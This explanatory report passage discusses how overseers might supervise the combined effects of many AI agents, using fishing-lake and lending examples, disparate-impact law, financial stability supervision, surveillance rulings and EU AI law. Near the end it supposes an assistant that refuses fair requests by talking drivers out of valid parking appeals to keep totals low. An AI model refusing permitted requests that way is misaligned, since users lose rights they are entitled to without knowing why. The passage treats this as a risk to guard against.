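An *operator* is an organisation that runs a group of agents, such as a bank or the company behind a popular assistant. Overseers can check single actions, as most do today, or keep those checks but set the limits based on the actions' combined effect. They can also hold each operator responsible for the combined effect of its agents' actions, or appoint a public supervisor to monitor all the operators together.

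| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action checks | Faulty or forbidden actions | Harm from acceptable actions | A rule and a record of each action |
| Per-action checks with limits set for the total | Overuse that individual limits can prevent | Changes since somebody last set the limits | An estimate of the safe total and the number of users |
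| Operator duty | Harm visible across one operator's agents | Harm that only several operators produce together | Records of outcomes across all the operator's agents |
| Public supervisor | Harm across operators | Harm that it doesn't measure or notices too late | Data from every operator and the power to act |

### A lake and ten lenders

In the earlier lake example, the fish can replace at most 10 tonnes a season. Agents at five companies send out boats that keep to their licensed hours, and each company catches 2.4 tonnes a season, or 12 in all. Every trip passes its per-action check, but the fish run out.

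An authority that limits the total catch could shorten the hours so that each of the five companies catches 1.8 tonnes a season, or 9 tonnes in total. That total is safe while the lake holds 50 tonnes of fish. If disease cuts the stock to 30 tonnes, the fish add only 8.4 tonnes a season, and the same hours shrink the stock further. A sixth company with the same licence would also raise the catch to 10.8 tonnes, more than the lake can ever replace in a season.

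An operator duty would hold a company responsible if it sent out fifty boats that each caught a little. But a company that takes 2.4 tonnes can truthfully say that its fleet would do no lasting damage if it fished alone. The duty works only if someone gives each company a share of the safe total, and no single company knows enough to work out that total. A public supervisor could survey the fish, see what all five companies catch, and cut each company to 1.2 tonnes when the stock falls to 30 tonnes. The stock would then grow by 2.4 tonnes in the next season.

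Suppose ten lenders use agents that deduct points for uncertainty. Each approves 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 80% of equally creditworthy applicants with thin files. All ten rely on one credit bureau's score for applicants with thin files, so they all reject the same 20% of them.

Checking that equal scores get equal decisions finds nothing wrong. An authority that had studied the whole market could narrow the gap at every lender by capping the deduction for uncertainty. An operator duty could do the same by requiring each lender to compare its approval rates for the two groups and explain or correct the difference. Even if all ten lenders then approved 90% of both groups, they would still reject the same 10% of people with thin files, because they share a score.

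A public supervisor with all ten lenders' records could detect this and ask half the lenders to judge thin-file applicants by their rent payments instead. If each method rejected 10% and their errors were unrelated, all ten lenders would reject about 1% of these applicants.

The operator duty protects the borrowers better than it protects the fish, because a lender can see its approval gap in its own records, whereas a fishing company's safe catch depends on how much the other companies take. Overseers can therefore use different arrangements for different harms.

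Judging outcomes is demanding even inside one organisation. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues expect it to reduce violations only if software can stop any important action and the monitor is accurate and fast enough to act before serious harm occurs. They would also count the drawbacks, including delays, lost business and restrictions on agents doing nothing harmful. They say the organisation should narrow or reject the system if those drawbacks are too great or the outcome can't be measured.

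### American law on unequal effects

American discrimination law has judged patterns of decisions since 1971. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, an employer required a high school diploma or test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the employer couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that this could be unlawful without proof that the employer meant to discriminate. Lawyers call such liability *disparate impact*.

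A gap in outcomes between groups doesn't by itself break the law. The person suing must show that a particular policy causes the gap, and the defendant can then show that the policy serves a legitimate purpose. Even then, the policy may be unlawful if another one would serve that purpose with less unequal effects. For instance, a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft might reject more women than men. The requirement would probably be lawful if income at that level predicts repayment of that amount of credit.

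The federal government has been withdrawing from this approach since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal money. The health department did the same in July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), and the Education Department followed that month, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

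The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made the change for credit. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July and removed the "effects test" that the regulation had recognised for nearly fifty years. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its inspections and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

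The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, and the CFPB mainly argues that the credit law has no such language. Opponents read the text differently and cite congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed judging effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this law allows disparate-impact claims. Fair-housing groups sued over the rule in May (NFHA, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October.

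Mortgage lenders, however, can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, and a federal department can't repeal the act. The housing department has proposed removing its own disparate-impact regulation and leaving the matter to the courts, but this was still a proposal in August (HUD, 2026). Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep analysing the effects of their lending, because they can still be liable under the act and many state laws.

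Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and mortgage lenders are asking a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The ten lenders might therefore have to examine their combined outcomes for mortgages in any state, but for car loans only in certain states.

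Both agencies also give policy reasons against judging effects. The CFPB fears that lenders will start to consider race or sex to avoid a gap in outcomes, or will avoid cheaper and better methods because they can't predict the effects. HUD adds that organisations may have to pay for an investigation just to learn that they have a gap. In its view, judging effects seems to make the law both forbid and require treating people differently by race, because an organisation may have to do so to even out the results.

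Lenders can often avoid that conflict by changing a policy for everybody. If they accept every applicant's rent payments as evidence of creditworthiness, they don't need to know anyone's race. Avoiding the conflict is harder when no alternative policy predicts repayment equally well, but then the legitimate-purpose defence should protect the lender.

Many opponents of the CFPB's rule argued that AI makes the effects test more important. The lending case supports them, because an investigator looking for a prejudiced motive would find only a formula that deducts points for uncertainty. The formula's designers may have wanted only to avoid bad loans.

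Even at full strength, however, disparate-impact law is an operator duty. It normally applies to one lender's policies, so it would not protect people rejected by all ten lenders if those rejections fell at equal rates on each group. It also covers only characteristics named in legislation. These don't include having a thin credit file, so people with thin files have a claim only if the policy also falls more heavily on, say, one ethnic group.

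### Supervising the whole financial system

Financial supervisors learned from the 2008 crisis that the financial system can be in danger even when each bank looks sound. Suppose ten banks each hold £100 million of the same bond, and each sensibly sells a tenth of its holding whenever the price drops 5%. One bank's sale of £10 million hardly affects the market. If all ten sell at once, the £100 million of sales may push the price down another 5%, which sets off a new round of sales.

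In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for watching for this. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the committee's main task as identifying, monitoring, and removing or reducing risks to the whole system. The committee can require banks to hold extra capital. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, it cut this requirement from 1% to zero so that banks could keep lending.

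The committee, a public supervisor, adjusted the requirement for each bank after looking at the whole system, and it didn't have to show that any bank had done wrong. A supervisor of AI agents could do much the same, for example by lowering every operator's request rate while a public service is under strain.

Supervisors have begun to apply this thinking to AI. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, examined how they could monitor AI adoption. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) notes the FSB's concern about financial firms' reliance on a few suppliers, which could create a monoculture.

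In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the committee found that firms were not yet using agents in a way that threatened the financial system, but warned that the risk could rise quickly. It asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank is also running simulations to study "herding", in which agents react alike, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

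Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in a speech in Portugal. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports her view that existing frameworks weren't designed for autonomous agents and that people probably can't approve everything agents do. She also warned that trading agents could make markets more volatile if they respond to uncertainty in similar ways. Human approval wouldn't reliably prevent that, since ten people could each approve a sale that is sensible on its own.

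Most action so far has been research and advice. In June, the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms on areas such as governance, cyber risk and suppliers (TechInformed, *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). The FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* lists them as final. They aren't binding, but Linklaters expects that supervisors may use them to judge whether firms are meeting existing duties (*FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). Britain can also place technology suppliers under direct oversight as "critical third parties", but in April the government said only that it expected to make its first decisions during 2026 (Bruce, 2026).

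Finance is also unusually easy to supervise. Banks need a licence and must report to their supervisors, and a sudden fall shows up in market prices within seconds. Nobody licenses the users of personal assistants, and no market price shows how many patients have given up on booking a doctor. A supervisor for agents in general would have to build much of what financial supervisors already have.

### When lawful observations become a search

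American courts have faced a similar question about police surveillance. Officers may follow a car along a public street without a warrant, but a record of a month's public journeys can reveal a person's religion, illnesses and friendships. Under the *mosaic theory*, observations that are lawful separately can together become a search, for which the police normally need a warrant.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police tracked a suspected drug dealer's car by satellite for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was a search, but the majority relied on officers having physically attached a device to the car. Five of the nine justices, writing separately, indicated that tracking for so long could be a search even without an attached device. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, containing nearly 13,000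 points. The court held 5–4 that they needed a warrant. It decided only that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and left open whether obtaining fewer would be.

The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2012 that courts should reject the mosaic theory because they can't draw a workable line. They would have to decide how long surveillance may last, which methods count, and whether to add together what different officers learned. An officer who lawfully follows a car on Monday would also need to know when another day of watching will turn the whole investigation into a search.

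The same difficulty arises with compositional leakage. When a group of agents answers questions about a pharmacy's customers, a rule against revealing too much in total has to specify whose answers count together and over what period. The list of harmful conclusions described earlier is more precise than a general ban, because an operator can test whether the answers together reveal that John is worried about his heart.

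Later rulings suggest that courts can at least decide individual cases. Massachusetts' highest court held in 2020 that the use of four number-plate cameras on two bridges revealed too little about a driver to count as a search, but that the use of enough cameras in enough places would count as one. It did not say how many would be enough. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against a programme in which aeroplanes photographed most of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, but the police could identify them by combining the pictures with other records. The majority considered what the whole programme could reveal rather than any single photograph.

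Kerr's objection still has force, because police in another city can't tell from these rulings how many cameras they may install. A legislature could set a limit, which would be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but police would know it in advance. These cases also concern one government that collects and combines the records, so they don't show who should be held responsible when three companies' assistants each hold one fact about a pregnant woman.

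### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general duty for operators, though it was not written with populations of agents in mind. It treats credit scoring as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks and monitor the systems after release, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. A lender must also assess which groups its use of such a system could harm. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

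Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that manages a fishing fleet or looks for doctors' appointments might therefore fall outside most of the act's duties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harms to society that can spread on a large scale. That duty could cover some collective harms, but it applies to model developers, who may not know what agents built on their models are doing.

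The act assumes that regulators can treat a system as a distinct product with fairly stable risks and divide responsibility neatly between those who build it and those who use it. Gardhouse and colleagues think agents make all these assumptions less reliable. They also argue that occasional inspections aren't enough to oversee agents that act continuously. The interaction clause might prompt a developer to test ten lenders' agents together, but it doesn't give the developer access to the other nine lenders' records.

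Since 2023, the Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks at least once a year, and to submit to independent audits. The risks include effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights, and platforms must consider how automated use of their services contributes to them. National regulators and the European Commission also publish a yearly overview of the main risks across services, which is a small step towards a public supervisor.

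This shows that legislators can write an operator duty about combined outcomes. A large marketplace would have to consider the combined effect of thousands of shopping agents on its site if that effect endangered one of the listed interests. But the act covers services that host content for the public or search the web, so a personal assistant that acts on other companies' sites may fall outside it. The list of risks also doesn't clearly cover an overloaded booking site or an empty lake.

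### Objections to judging the total

**People need to know in advance what is allowed.** A fishing company can't plan its season if the legality of its catch depends on how much four competitors catch. Publishing a limit before the season and changing it only on announced dates would solve this, but the limit would sometimes be out of date. At the lake, an outdated limit matters little at first, because with 30 tonnes left and a catch of 9, the stock falls by only 0.6 tonnes in a season. A website could crash under a sudden surge before the next announced date, so its operator would need a published formula that lowers the limit automatically as the load rises.

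It would also be unfair to punish one operator for what others' agents do. One lender can't make the other nine use a different credit score. An operator's duty should therefore cover only outcomes it can see and change, such as its own approval gap or its assigned share of a total. For other outcomes, a public supervisor can require changes without accusing anybody, as the Financial Policy Committee does with capital requirements.

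Großmann warns against judging AI systems in hindsight. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, people might reasonably have approved. If transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging only by consequences would have to condemn the system that invented them. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by considering what someone could have known at the time. Großmann concludes that a harmful outcome can't by itself prove that a system was misaligned, and that people should define the target before they judge whether a system met it.

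That argument works well against treating a bad collective outcome as proof of a bad agent, but less well against monitoring collective outcomes, because an overseer can also choose the measure and threshold in advance and treat a breach as a reason to change the limits. Großmann himself wants political and institutional measures alongside technical ones.

A harder problem is choosing the measure. In the lending case, approval rates of 90% and 80% indicated harm because the two groups were equally creditworthy. But if 90% of one group and 80% of the other would repay, a lender that predicted perfectly who would do so would show the same gap without rejecting anyone who would repay. The lender could close the gap only by rejecting people who would repay or lending to people who wouldn't. Another objection, from HUD, is that the racial categories commonly used in such comparisons are arbitrary.

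An overseer who checks only single actions has also chosen a measure. For example, a rule that applicants with equal credit scores get equal decisions accepts whatever the score deducts for having little credit history, even though the rule sounds neutral. The choice of measure is easier to challenge when the overseer has to publish it and give reasons.

Agents might also refuse fair requests to keep the total down. If a developer were held responsible for overloading the parking appeals office, its cheapest solution might be an assistant that talks drivers out of appealing. A driver with a good case would lose a right because of other people's appeals, and might never find out why. The duty should therefore govern how operators time and combine requests, while the office decides which appeals to accept and has to justify its refusals. Some limits do require refusals, as when a lake can't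 supply a catch of 12 tonnes a season. Users should then at least know how the authority shared out the catch.

Finally, a supervisor needs data. For the lake, five catch totals and a survey of the fish are enough, and no information about individuals is needed. Supervising lending is much more intrusive. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for certain loans such as mortgages, so analysts often estimate it from people's names and addresses. Some who commented on the CFPB's rule asked whether lenders could still lawfully make such estimates. Matching applications across lenders would also create the kind of combined record that worried the court in *Carpenter*. A random sample of applicants would expose fewer people and still show roughly how many can't borrow anywhere. The supervisor should get the full records only if the sample reveals a serious problem.

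### Whether institutions can adapt without new oversight

Some people doubt that this new oversight is necessary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that will take decades to transform society, and they favour making existing institutions more resilient. Schmitz and colleagues think governments can already stop most flooding with the tools they have. A new supervisor could also be slow, or fall under the influence of the companies it oversees.

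The experience of curl and STOC partly supports this view. Both changed their rules quickly without a supervisor, because they saw the overload themselves and controlled what they accepted. People with thin credit files are harder to help in this way, because each lender sees only an ordinary rejected application and no institution has an overload to respond to.

The market might adapt instead. One lenders' group told the CFPB that its members have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people. An eleventh lender could profit by lending to creditworthy people the other ten rejected, but only if it didn't rely on the same score or a similar model. A supervisor could first measure how many people are shut out, then wait to see whether new lenders reach them before ordering changes.

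It makes sense to use the least intrusive arrangement that can detect the harm. For the lake, this means limits based on the total, with somebody responsible for updating them. For gaps within one lender, it means making the operator responsible for detecting them. The case for a public supervisor is strongest where a serious harm is visible only across operators and the operators have no reason to correct it. None of these arrangements has been used with a large population of AI agents yet, so overseers should try them on a small scale and compare the results.

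If the people affected had a real say, as Viljoen demands, they would also help decide what counts as harm. For the lake, residents and fishing crews could debate how much to catch. For lending, a citizens' council like those Kasy suggests could decide how large a gap needs an explanation and how many people may be shut out before the supervisor acts. The council would need to include people who can't get a loan anywhere, and the supervisor could invite some of those it finds in its sample.
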